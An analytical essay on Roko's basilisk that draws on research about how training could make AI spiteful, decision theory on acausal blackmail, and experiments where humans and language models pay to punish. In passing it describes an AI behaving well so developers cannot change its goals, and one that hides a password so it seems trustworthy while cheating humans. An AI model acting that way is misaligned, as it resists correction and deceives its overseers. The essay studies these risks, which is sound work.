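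A second difficulty is that Yudkowsky was writing about an AI with goals designed by its programmers and no social instincts at the start. He mentioned only in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature. He expected such an AI to be so confused that it might instead burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. He treated learning from human writing as an oddity, but it is now the normal way to build an AI. Today's language models begin by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it by or about angry people. Such a model can produce a human-looking reaction without having evolved one, but it may or may not have a lasting motive behind the reaction.

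### How training could produce spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how an AI might come to want to harm people. It was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes AI could cause. The report defines spite as wanting, at least in some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. This definition covers an AI that wants to harm everyone, one that hates a particular group, and one that wants revenge on those it thinks have wronged it.

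Spite in this sense is a final goal, so torturing Ann would give a spiteful AI something it wanted but serve no further purpose. The AI also need not believe, as Kant or Moore would, that she deserves to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways such a goal could develop without anyone intending it.

**Spite as a commitment device.** Training could favour spite for the same reason Frank thinks evolution favoured tempers. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. The more certain a driver is that the other will keep going, the more sense it makes to swerve. If developers trained many AIs on games like this, one that enjoyed crashing would often win because the others would swerve, provided they could tell it was spiteful. In mathematical models where players cannot observe each other's preferences, selection does not favour spite.

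An AI trained this way would have learned to frighten the other players in its training games. Ann was not one of them, so her behaviour could not have rewarded the AI for wanting to hurt people like her. It might still extend the habit to her, but only by mistake.

Training can reward spite directly if developers run two programs in the same game and keep whichever scores higher. Suppose one program has 10 points and the other has 12. The first can either earn 1 more point or destroy 5 of its opponent's. If it earns the point, it loses 12 to 11, but if it does the damage, it wins 10 to 7. After many rounds, the surviving programs may have harming others as a goal in itself, whether or not anyone is afraid of them. The Center therefore recommends that developers judge programs by their own scores instead of by rank.

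An AI trained to imitate human behaviour could learn spite from people, because it will see them retaliate even when it does them no good. The simplest way to predict such people may be to act as though it wanted revenge itself. Developers could remove some of these examples from the data, or ask the people who provide demonstrations to behave less vengefully, but they couldn't easily remove revenge from everything humans have written.

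An AI may become spiteful by applying something that worked well in training to situations where it works badly. Human vengeance may be an example of this kind of faulty generalization. People may want revenge because it once deterred attackers, but they often still want it when it cannot deter anyone. The Center points out that various religions have taught that sinners will suffer forever, which is far more punishment than living in small groups could have required.

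Its own example for AI uses a rule from game theory called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player cheats once and then punish that player for the rest of the game. If training produces a group of AIs that all follow this rule, none of them cheats, because cheating would bring permanent punishment, and so none of them ever punishes. Training can correct only what an AI actually does. An AI that would punish a cheat for a million years behaves exactly like one that would stop after a year, so training doesn't push it towards moderation.

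The first real punishment would come after training, when the AI met someone who cheated or did something it took for cheating. It might see Ann's refusal to help as cheating. The Center adds that the wish to punish may be simpler to learn than the skill of working out when punishment is useful. If so, an AI might acquire the wish instead of the skill.

All four mechanisms are possible, but the Center does not claim that any of them is likely. It says a general wish to harm everyone is rare even in humans. It is also uncertain whether spite an AI learned in training would last until it became a superintelligence. The rough motives an AI picks up early might become a final goal, which it would protect by behaving well while its developers could still change it. Or those motives might disappear, so that its goals depended only on what its training rewarded overall and on what a system of its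 kind learns most easily.

The Center wants AIs to be able to deter others from cheating them, so developers can't just train AIs never to punish. It admits that nobody yet has a good test for telling useful punishment from spite.

### What an angry AI would mean for Roko's argument

In Roko's argument, Ann can avoid torture by giving money. The threat influences her only if she expects the AI to torture her for refusing and spare her for giving. An angry or spiteful AI might torture people other than those who refused.

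The best-known angry AI in fiction is AM, in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967). AM began as a computer for fighting a world war. It became conscious and killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it kept alive to torture. When the story takes place, it has been torturing them for 109 years. It hates human beings because they gave it a mind that could think and create but left it trapped inside a machine, where it could use its abilities only to fight.

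In Roko's argument the AI is grateful to its makers and punishes everyone else, whereas AM resents its makers. If Ann expected an AI like AM, donating would be the worst thing she could do, because it would make her one of its creators. The donors Roko worried about might have even more to fear, because they wanted to fund a safe AI, and a resentful one might blame them for the restrictions its designers placed on it.

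Other grudges are just as easy to imagine. An AI might hate the engineers who retrained it, the users who insulted it, or everyone who spoke a certain language. Or it might hate nobody in particular and hurt whoever was easiest to reach. Then it probably wouldn't torment Ann after her death, because rebuilding her would take far more work than tormenting a living person.

Human anger isn't random, and an AI that had learned its anger from humans might be angry about similar things. People resent those who abandon them, so perhaps an AI would resent those who could have helped it and didn't. But people also resent parents who brought them into a miserable life. An AI could also take its targets from what it had read, and the writing that language models learn from almost certainly includes accounts of both Roko's basilisk and AM. Ann can't know which it would copy.

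Suppose she decides that an angry AI would be equally likely to torture her whether or not she gave money. She puts the chance that the AI will exist at 50%, and the chance that it would torture her if it did at 1%. If she keeps her money, her risk of torture is 0.5%. Giving would raise the chance that the AI exists by one in a million, which would raise her risk to 0.500001%. The increase is tiny, but Roko's argument works only if giving lowers her risk. For that, she would need a reason to think the AI would be more likely to torture people who refused than people who helped, and the fact that it is angry isn't enough. If she wanted to spend money on reducing the danger, she would do better to pay for research into training AIs without spite.

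## Whether the threat could have influenced anyone in the past

An AI that isn't angry with Ann, and doesn't want her to suffer as an end in itself, would torture her only as part of a policy that serves its goals. On the figures used earlier, the policy has to raise her chance of giving by more than 4.3 percentage points. That depends on how strongly she would react if she expected torture, and on whether her expectation is connected to what the AI would do. Torture is frightening, so she might well react strongly, but it is much harder to see how she could know what the AI would do.

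### Why fear alone is not enough

In the case of the two boxes, a functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000 behind because a predictor put $1 million in the other box only for people who would do so. Nate Soares pointed out in 2022 that if a stranger had filled both boxes without predicting anything, a functional decision theorist would take both, because leaving money behind could not have made the stranger more generous. Similarly, even under functional decision theory, the AI has no reason to torture Ann unless her decision depended on what it would do.

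The AI therefore needs Ann to be somewhat sensitive to its real policy. Her sensitivity is how much more likely she is to expect punishment if the AI would punish than if it would not. If she is 60% likely to expect it in the first case and 50% likely in the second, her sensitivity is 10 percentage points.

Ann's fear gives the AI no reason to torture her if she would feel it just as strongly whatever the AI was going to do. Her fear would then be like a smoke alarm that rings day and night, which doesn't respond to fire however loud it is.

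Soares made his argument about promises. Suppose a superintelligence in a box offers a man half the universe to let it out. He looks over its code, doesn't really understand it, and puts the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. That seems better than anything he will get from the next AI, so he opens the box. Later the AI considers whether he would have kept the box shut if it had planned to cheat him. He would have opened it anyway, because he was guessing, and any AI that looked roughly the same would have got out. So it keeps the whole universe. If it looked back at Ann, it would find that she had been guessing too.

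Ann's fear might also be correlated with the AI's cruelty without depending on it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary disease in which a damaged artery both makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, but quitting doesn't repair the artery, so a functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking keeps smoking. Similarly, old stories about revenge might have both frightened Ann and taught the AI to be vengeful. People would then tend to have been more afraid in cases where the AI turned out to be cruel, but the AI's choosing mercy would not have made Ann any calmer.

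### What Ann would have to know

Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to put themselves in the position of a blackmail victim, even if they tried. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma can rely on each other only if each knows a great deal about how the other decides, even though both want the arrangement to work. Ann has no such partner, and she has no reason to want the AI's threat to work on her.

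For the threat to influence someone, she would have to know roughly which AI was coming. She would also have to know that it treated people's predictions of its decisions as depending on those decisions, since an AI that considered only the causal effects of its actions would leave her alone. She would have to be able to tell an AI that would really torture her from one that only wanted her to think so. The AI would then have to work out, long afterwards, that she had known all this.

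In his angry 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only detailed thought could give such an AI a motive to carry out its threat. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to think about one in that much detail.

A LessWrong user who found the basilisk troubling replied that the detail might not matter. Nobody can predict the exact moves of a strong chess program, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Similarly, Ann can predict that a superintelligence will want to exist. The reasoning from there to punishment is short enough for a human to follow. If she and the AI both go through it, they are like the two calculators working on the same sum, and she doesn't need to know anything about the rest of its mind.

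This is the best argument that someone like Ann could be sensitive to the AI's choice. But two calculators agree only if both finish the sum, and Ann stops at the thought that torturing people who refuse would make more people help. The AI can follow the same reasoning and then ask whether she could have known if it had decided not to torture. If she couldn't, it has no reason to torture her, and she reached the wrong answer because she stopped too soon. The troubled user accepted part of this, agreeing that if the AI can discard the reasoning, a human who found it sound was mistaken. Ann can use the chess comparison to help predict what the AI wants, but not to work out whether torture would help the AI get it.

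### Finishing the sum

The rise in Ann's chance of giving, *q*, can now be worked out:

*q* = sensitivity × how much likelier she is to give if she expects punishment

Suppose expecting punishment makes Ann 20 percentage points more likely to give. If her sensitivity is 1%, *q* is 0.2 points, far below the 4.3 points the policy requires.

In a group of a thousand women like Ann, each has a 20% chance of giving if she expects torture and never gives otherwise. If the AI would spare them all, 500 still expect torture, and about 100 give. The table shows what changes if the AI would torture those who refuse. As before, a gift is worth 0.001 units, torturing one woman subtracts 0.0001, and the AI has a 50% chance of existing.

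| Sensitivity | Women who expect torture | Women who give | Value of the extra gifts | Expected cost of the torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 100 | 0 | 0.0450 |
| 1% | 510 | 102 | 0.002 | 0.0449 |
| 10% | 600 | 120 | 0.020 | 0.0440 |
| 21.4% | 714 | 143 | 0.043 | 0.0429 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 200 | 0.100 | 0.0400 |

At a sensitivity of 1%, the AI has to be ready to torture 898 women to get two extra gifts. It would lose over twenty times as much from the torture as it would gain from the gifts. The policy breaks even at a sensitivity of about 21%.

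For the benevolent AI that Roko described, no sensitivity would be high enough. On the earlier figures it needs a rise of 75 points, and fear produces a rise of only 20, even in someone who predicts the AI perfectly. An indifferent AI that lost only a tenth as much by torturing people as the table assumes would need a sensitivity of only about 2.2%. The sensitivity it needs falls towards zero as that loss does.

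A defender of the basilisk could therefore say that a superintelligence will have so much computing power to spare that even the slightest sensitivity to its choice is reason enough to carry out the threat. Soares considered a similar suggestion about promises, that an AI might give up a single star system on the small chance that a human was responding to its choice. He put a star system at about one part in 10²⁴ of everything the AI could reach, which is roughly the chance of eighty coin tosses all landing heads.

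Soares guessed that the answer was yes. If the man never looked at the part of the AI that decided the matter, the AI can become almost certain of this by gathering enough evidence about him. A superintelligence that could rebuild Ann's mind could presumably check what her fear had depended on. If it had depended on a blog post and poor sleep, torturing her would not be worth even a tiny amount of resources.

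### Whether people could become better at predicting an AI

A sensitivity of 21% is a fairly low standard. A person would reach it by predicting correctly for about 61% of the AIs that would punish and about 61% of those that would not. Most people can predict their friends far better than that, but they learned to do so by watching their friends, and nobody has watched a superintelligence decide whether to torture the dead.

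Ann might do better if the builders published their design. Companies already publish the full contents of some AI models, but these are billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to work out a model's intentions from them. The AI that eventually decides about Ann may also be a much later system that the published one helped to design. Even a person who understood most of a mind might miss the part that mattered. Soares imagined an AI with a password hidden in its workings, which keeps its bargains only with those who understand it well enough to find the password. It would seem trustworthy to humans but cheat them, while dealing honestly with other superintelligences. An AI could fake a threat in the same way, by convincing anyone who only partly understood it that it would punish people.

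Better theory might help more. If someone proved that every sufficiently rational agent punishes people like Ann, or that none does, she could rely on the proof without reading any code. She would still have to know that the proof applied to the AI that people ended up building. Nobody is close to such a proof. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know whether functional decision theory is the best theory available, or even how to define "best" formally.

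It is therefore very unlikely that anyone who read Roko's post in 2010 came near a sensitivity of 21%. An engineer working on the last system before a superintelligence might come closer. But Soares thought that anyone who could tell which AIs would keep a bargain could probably build one that was good without a bargain. Similarly, an engineer who could tell that a design would torture people could change it or warn everyone else.

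### How refusal can prevent a threat

The formula for *q* also contains a number for how much Ann's fear changes what she does. If she would refuse no matter what she expected, that number is zero, and the AI gains nothing from torture even if she can read its mind perfectly.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case they call mechanical blackmail to illustrate the advantage of refusing. A blackmailer has information that would ruin both her and a man she knows. She writes a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000, unless the man pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, even she can't stop it. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay.

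If the man follows causal decision theory, he pays once the letter arrives, because he would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter. If he follows functional decision theory, he reasons that she will send the letter only if he would pay. He therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly doesn't send him the letter.

If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, refusing leads to some losses, because she will occasionally start the program against a man who won't pay. The table shows the average losses if she always blackmails people who would pay.

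| Chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay | Average loss for a man who pays | Average loss for a man who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the 0.09% case to show that the man should refuse even while holding the letter and knowing that she has made a mistake. (They also write that he should pay if the chance of error is 0.011%. On their own figures refusing would then cost only $110, so they probably meant 0.11%.)

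In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended a general rule of this kind, that people should accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a person would be better off if the other party had never thought about them. The man dying in the desert would be worse off, so his bargain with the driver is a trade, and he should pay her. Ann would be better off, so the AI's threat is blackmail. Yudkowsky also suggested leaving acausal bargains to a friendly superintelligence, which could undo whatever people had done out of fear of a blackmailer. A blackmailer who foresaw this would have nothing to gain from the threat.

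Refusing would protect Ann less if the AI applied one rule to everybody, because the rule could still benefit the AI if enough other people gave in. But an AI that could rebuild individual minds wouldn't need such a crude rule. It could exempt anyone on whom the threat would never have worked, and avoid using resources to torture them.

### Whether Ann can hold to a refusal

People are bad at binding themselves to a decision. Ann might resolve on Monday to ignore every threat and then give money in a panic on Thursday night. Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that when he first heard of updateless decision theory, he resolved to follow it from then on. He was later glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything, because he had known too little to commit wisely.

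But Ann doesn't need perfect resolve, only a firm habit of not giving in. Suppose that expecting torture makes her 5 percentage points more likely to give, instead of 20. The policy is then worthwhile only if the sensitivity is above about 86%, rather than about 21%. If fear moves her by less than 4.3 points, the policy isn't worthwhile at any sensitivity on these figures. She would need a firmer habit if torture had a smaller downside for the superintelligence.

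### Threateners who commit first

An AI might still gain an advantage by committing before Ann does. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's bad behaviour created their options. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to any threat they believe. When two such agents play Chicken, one driver can win by throwing out his steering wheel where the other can see it. Each therefore wants to do it first, which produces a commitment race.

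Who is first in this race depends on whether an agent has learned of the other's commitment by the time it makes its own choice. If Ann thinks about the AI's commitment before she has settled on a rule for herself, the AI is in effect ahead of her, even though it doesn't exist yet. The AI could also bind itself far more firmly than she can, by rewriting its own code.

Soares thought that a sensible agent would refuse even then, and he called this a fairly strong guess. If the agent gave in to threateners who had made themselves unable to back down, others would do the same to get its money. So a threatener who binds itself hoping to profit should get nothing. Soares was describing a superintelligence that refuses to give in to humans, but Ann could follow the same rule.

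Chicken can also end with both drivers throwing out their steering wheels. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's demands as bullying, and they end up in a war that neither wanted. Each committed before it knew enough because waiting would have let the other go first.

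An AI in such a hurry might adopt a rule of punishing everyone who had failed to help it, without first working out whether the rule could influence people like Ann. It might then be unable to drop the rule when it found that it had influenced nobody. Ann's refusal would not protect her, because the AI would be torturing her by mistake. This is perhaps the most likely way for a policy of punishment to hurt her. But the AI would be hurrying to influence other powerful agents, so Ann would be hurt this way only if the rule it chose also happened to cover humans who had already made their decisions.

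Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and other researchers are still working on them. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that firm commitments could help AIs cooperate. For example, each AI could promise to cooperate only with others bound by the same promise. But such commitments could also let AIs lock in demands that can't all be met.

### The missing proof

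Yudkowsky called it obvious in 2010 that people should trade with others but ignore blackmail, though he also wrote that nobody had yet proved it formally. Mechanical blackmail shows that refusing is better than paying when the blackmailer adjusts her behaviour to the victim, but it doesn't prove the general claim.

Suppose that Ann and the AI can read each other perfectly. If Ann refuses every threat, the AI does best by never punishing her, and she does best by keeping her money. If she gives in to any AI that would punish her for refusing, the AI does best by being willing to punish her, and she does best by paying. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Ann prefers the first and the AI prefers the second, and nobody has shown that rational agents must reach the one Ann prefers. One LessWrong commenter concluded that whether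 acausal blackmail works is partly up to its possible victims, and recommended choosing not to respond.

### The best case for still being afraid

Someone who accepts all this can still worry about the size of the stakes. In mechanical blackmail, refusing is right only if the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1%, which is the $1,000 payment divided by the $1,000,000 of damage. If Ann thinks the torture would be a billion times worse for her than losing the gift, then by the same calculation she should refuse only if the chance of an AI torturing her anyway is below one in a billion. She can hardly be that confident, because the AI might misjudge her or commit itself too early, or Soares might be wrong.

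Arguing this way, the troubled LessWrong user guessed that responding to the basilisk changed the chance of some terrible outcome by more than one in a thousand, and possibly by more than one in a hundred. Another user put his own chance of being resurrected and tortured for this reason closer to one in ten billion. Neither had any way to measure these chances. Several people compared the worry to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands a man's wallet and promises him an absurdly large reward by magic. The troubled user thought the comparison unfair because a superintelligence, unlike a magical mugger, is something many sensible people expect.

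But the one-in-a-billion calculation assumes that Ann will be safe if she gives. Suppose two companies, North and South, are competing to build the first superintelligence. A gift to North raises the chance that North's AI will exist by one in a million, and lowers the chance that South's will by about the same amount. North's AI would benefit if Ann believed it would torture her for refusing to help North, and South's AI would benefit just as much if she believed it would torture her for helping. If she can't tell what either AI would do, neither has a reason to torture her. If one of them might torture her by mistake, the other might too.

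As with an angry AI, giving helps Ann only if it lowers her total risk of torture. Giving won't lower that risk if South's AI is as likely to torture her for giving as North's AI is to torture her for refusing.

The troubled user doubted that the two risks would cancel out, because far more people have heard of an AI that punishes those who refuse to help than of one that punishes those who help, so humans and AIs might both settle on the better-known threat. But how well known an idea is has little to do with which AI people end up building. The user also suggested that all the possible AIs might agree to threaten humans as a group, because they would all want to exist. Another commenter replied that the AIs are rivals, since making one more likely makes the others less likely. Some of them might also care about humans and oppose such an agreement.

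The two risks may not be exactly equal, and with stakes as high as endless torture, even a small difference could outweigh the price of a gift. But Ann doesn't know which risk is larger, so she can't tell whether giving would make her safer. Giving out of fear would also show that threats work on her, which would make her a better target for every other AI with a demand. English kings had a similar problem when they paid Viking raiders to leave and the raiders came back for larger sums.

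## Whether people and present AI systems punish when nothing can be gained

Ann probably can't predict the AI well enough for a policy of torturing people like her to be worthwhile. An AI that wanted retribution, or had a temper, might torture her anyway. Nobody can test a superintelligence for either trait, but economists and psychologists have long used games to study whether people will pay to punish strangers, and researchers have recently tried similar games on language models, which learn largely from human writing.

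People usually punish from mixed motives. To find out whether they want the suffering itself, an experimenter has to remove every other benefit of punishing and see whether they still pay to punish.

### Punishment that the culprit never discovers

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, hid the punishment from the person who suffered it. In Zurich, 111 men with an average age of 23 played the punisher in a three-person game. The punisher and a bystander each got 5 Swiss francs, which they could keep or entrust to the third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied any money the trustee received by a number between two and six. He could send back half, a quarter or none of what one of the two had given him, while a computer decided what he repaid the other. The punisher then got another 5 francs and could spend any of it to punish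 the trustee, who lost 20 centimes for every 10 spent.

If the multiplier was four and the punisher handed over his 5 francs, the trustee then had 20 francs, not counting the bystander's money. Returning half would have left each of them with 10. If the trustee kept everything, the punisher could spend 3 francs to take 6 from him. Punishing would not get any of the money back, and the two men would never play each other again.

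In some games the trustee would get a letter telling him whether the punisher had punished him, and by how much. In others he would never find out, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much he had received at the start or how much the computer had made him repay. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing they understood this.

Even when the punishment was hidden, the men punished greedy trustees more often than fair ones and spent more on doing so. Deterrence alone cannot explain this, because a trustee who never learns of his punishment cannot behave better as a result. The table shows how strongly the trustee's repayment affected the men's decisions to punish, using Cohen's *d*, which compares the size of an effect with the variation in the data. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

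| Whom the trustee treated well or badly | Would he learn of the punishment? | Effect on how often the men punished | Effect on how much they spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The punisher | Yes | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| The punisher | No | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| The bystander | Yes | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| The bystander | No | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The last figure just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, so the evidence is weakest for hidden punishment on someone else's behalf. The men also punished more when the trustee would find out. They may have wanted to improve his behaviour, but Crockett and colleagues point out that they may also have wanted more retribution, since a trustee who learns that someone has punished him may feel bad as well as being poorer.

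Hidden punishment might have come from envy of a richer player, or from spite. To check this, the experimenters included games in which the computer made all the trustee's decisions for him. A punisher who only wanted to make the trustee poorer would have punished him just as heavily in these games. But the men punished a trustee more when he had chosen to keep the money than when the computer had kept it for him, even though the amounts were the same. They were reacting to what he had done, as Moore or Kant would have expected. (A few men also punished trustees who had returned half, and they spent as much on it when the trustee would never know. That looks more like spite.)

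These men were in much the same position as the AI would be with Ann, because they knew that punishing could not change what the culprit did. They also knew it would cost them very little. Each man played 54 games, and the experimenters picked one at random to pay out, so spending a franc on punishment cost him less than two centimes on average. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much people will sacrifice for retribution, but better evidence about what they do when they give up almost nothing to punish, as a singleton would. But many people who would take a few francs from a stranger would be horrified at the thought of torturing him.

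### What punishers think they are doing

After the games, the men rated their own motives on a five-point scale. They gave deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Their ratings for deterrence were fairly accurate, since men who rated it highly also tended to spend more on punishment when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42). But their ratings for retribution barely correlated with how much they spent punishing greedy trustees in secret (0.02). Some may have been embarrassed to admit that they wanted revenge, and others may not have realised that they did.

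Crockett and colleagues mention a similar pattern in earlier research. People often say they support punishment because it prevents crime, but when they choose a punishment for an imaginary offender, they pay more attention to how serious the crime was than to whether he is likely to commit another. Asking an AI why it would punish somebody may therefore be a poor test of its motives. If it had learned to explain punishment from human writing, it might talk about deterrence even if deterrence had played no part in its choice.

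Even people who step in on a stranger's behalf may be partly protecting themselves. Krasnow et al. (2016) found that when punishers don't know how someone would treat them, they assume that a person who mistreats others would mistreat them too, and that the people who assume this are the ones who punish. When punishers do know, they base their decision on that. Krasnow et al. conclude that the human urge to punish evolved to defend the punisher's own interests. On that account, the men in Zurich punished out of a habit that is usually protective, even though it protected nobody in their case.

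Other experiments changed who would hear about the punishment. *Punishment*, a 2019 review article, points out that if people punish to warn everyone else, they should do it only where others can see. The evidence it describes is mixed. In one game, people punished more when someone was watching, even though advertising their punishments could not help or deter anyone. In another, players spent more on punishing partners who refused to help them when future partners would hear of it, and partners did more often help players with a reputation for punishing.

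People may also punish differently when they have to decide together. In *Third-Party Punishment* (2014), outsiders could punish the players of a prisoner's dilemma that was played once. When the outsiders were groups, they punished more if the penalty could deter than if it could only be retribution. Courts often leave serious cases to a jury or several judges. Deciding together may make people think more about consequences, but a singleton would not have to consult anyone.

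### Harming strangers who have done nothing wrong

Some people will hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to do this at no cost to themselves, and the victim could not recognise the harm as spite.

The experiment was a two-round auction, according to Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained*. The highest bidder won the item but paid only the second-highest bid, and everyone learned the highest bid before the second round. Suppose a man has the highest bid, $50, and a woman has the next highest, $20. If she doesn't want the item at more than $50, she has lost, and what he pays doesn't affect her. He pays $20 if she leaves her bid alone, but she can safely raise it to $49 and make him pay that instead.

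Kimbrough and Reiss found spiteful behavior by accident while studying why people bid too much in online auctions. Most people did either no harm or as much as they could, and about 70% behaved consistently over time.

It makes sense that few people chose something in between. Someone who loses nothing by hurting another person will have a reason to continue if he has even a slight wish to hurt him, unless he is also reluctant to do so. The same would be true of a superintelligence that lost almost nothing by torturing people. But people in the auction could only make a stranger pay a higher price, and those who did might well have stopped at a lower limit if they had been causing pain.

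The bidders may also have envied the person about to win, but the AI would have no reason to envy Ann. More importantly for Roko's argument, the victims in the auction had not refused to help anyone, so giving money would not protect Ann from this kind of spite.

### Language models that pay to punish unfairness

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had four language models play a punishment game. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, none of which is among the strongest models today. They ran each model 1,017 times, each time with a description of a different volunteer that included age, gender and personality test scores. They then compared the models with the volunteers.

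The player in this game watches one person divide 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. The player has 10 points of his own and can give up between zero and nine of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's share to nothing. He watches 60 pairs and never meets anyone twice, so he gains no points by punishing.

All four models punished more than the people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for R1. If people punished 30% of the time, for example, o3-mini would punish about 83% of the time and R1 about 95%.

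The people punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishing took more of their own points. The models rarely punished an equal split, but they punished heavily at 16 points to 14 and not much more at 20 to 10. The number of points they had to give up also affected their decisions less. A model that punished every unequal split, regardless of the points it lost, would give up nine of its ten points to wipe out the earnings of someone who had kept two points more than his partner.

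An all-or-nothing rule like this would be alarming in a powerful AI, because it would not reserve severe punishment for serious wrongs. If the AI counted Ann's kitchen as a wrong, it might punish her as heavily as a murderer. But some of what the models did doesn't look like a harsh sense of justice. GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishment cost it more. Neither anger nor fairness explains this, and the model may have misunderstood the game.

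### What reported emotion adds

Liu and colleagues also asked the players to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, after seeing the division and again after deciding whether to punish. The worse players said they felt after seeing an unfair division, the more they tended to punish. The correlation was −0.19 for people, −0.10 for GPT-3.5, −0.44 for V3, −0.62 for R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. People and every model except GPT-3.5 also reported feeling better after punishing than after letting the divider off.

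Emotion had less influence on punishment by people when punishing was expensive, whereas the feelings that o3-mini and R1 reported mattered most in that case. R1's written reasoning used more words about emotion and fewer about fairness than people's explanations did.

When the researchers ran the game again without asking players about their feelings, players punished less. Asking about feelings increased punishment more in GPT-3.5, V3 and R1 than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. In another comparison, people punished more after rating their feelings than after marking the answer to a sum on the same kind of grid, so the grid itself was not the cause.

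Liu and colleagues take this as the first evidence that emotion can cause a language model to punish, and suggest that its decision may come from something like an emotional state. A simpler explanation is that a language model's next words depend on all the text before them, including its own earlier answers. If it has just written that it feels terrible about an unfair division, it would be odd for it to then forgive the divider, because people in its training text seldom do that. So the question could make it punish more without strengthening any feeling. The researchers did not look inside the models for anything like an emotional state, but they recommend that others do.

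The explanation might not matter to a victim, since a copy of Ann would be in just as much pain if the AI tortured her only because an angry speech usually ends in violence. But it would matter to anyone trying to prevent the torture. If a model was harsh because it had been asked about its feelings, developers could make it less harsh by not asking, but that would do little about a lasting hatred.

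Punishment could also still have had a use in this game. A divider who loses all his points can tell that something has gone wrong, and may be fairer to his next partner. In this respect the game is more like the Zurich games in which the trustee got a letter than the ones in which he never knew. Each point was also worth a hundredth of a yuan to the volunteers but nothing to the models, which only wrote that they would give up points.

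### Punishing in private

People who punish in public may be trying to look trustworthy. Cross, Haber and Yamins tested how strong this motive would be in a population simulated with OpenAI's GPT-4o (*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, July 2025). Each simulated person saw a player keep all of his $10 instead of sharing it, and could spend $2 to take $6 from him. A newcomer then decided how much money to entrust to the simulated person.

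In the public version, where the newcomer knew whether this person had punished the selfish player, 64.8% chose to punish, compared with 48.9% in the private version, where the newcomer would never know. Punishment fell by 16 percentage points, or about a quarter, when it could no longer improve anybody's reputation. The simulated punishers could gain from punishing in public, because newcomers entrusted more money to people they knew had punished the selfish player than to people they knew had not.

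Cross and colleagues think the remaining punishment came from a wish to uphold fairness for its own sake. It may instead have been meant to teach the selfish player a lesson, since he lost his $6 with or without an audience. Unlike the Zurich experiment, the private version did not hide the punishment from the person punished.

We can also learn little about GPT-4o itself from the 48.9% figure, because the researchers gave each simulated person a background and personality, then asked what approach someone like that would take to fairness and making money. Without these characters, GPT-4o punished 100% of the time. A language model can behave quite differently depending on whom it is asked to be, and it is unclear which character, if any, a superintelligence developed from such a model would settle into.

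### Models that punish the wrong players

In a public goods game, four players each get 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who puts one in loses 0.6 tokens overall, while the group gains 0.6. In some versions, a player can then spend a token to take three from somebody else. Human players mostly use this to punish people who keep their tokens, and contributions rise. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses human experiments for comparison. In the tenth and last round of those experiments, people contributed about 15 tokens with punishment and 3 without it.

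Teo ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A model's size is the number of adjustable values in it, given here in billions. A positive figure in the table's middle column means that players who contributed more received more punishment.

| Size of the model | Change in punishment received for each extra token contributed | Change in last-round contributions when punishment was available |
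|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +0.07 | −0.25 tokens |
| 1.5 billion | +0.62 | −2.20 tokens |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | −2.32 tokens |
| 7 billion | +0.54 | −1.97 tokens |
| 14 billion | +0.41 | −2.18 tokens |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.51 tokens |

Three of the six model sizes clearly punished generous players more than selfish ones. Only the largest clearly punished selfish players more, as most people would. Contributions fell slightly at every size.

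Some people also punish generous players, often in revenge for having been punished themselves. Teo found little sign of this in the models. The punishment a player received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12). But the models never learned who had punished them, so this is weaker evidence against grudges than it seems. To retaliate, a model would have to guess who was responsible, as a person might when punishing generous players.

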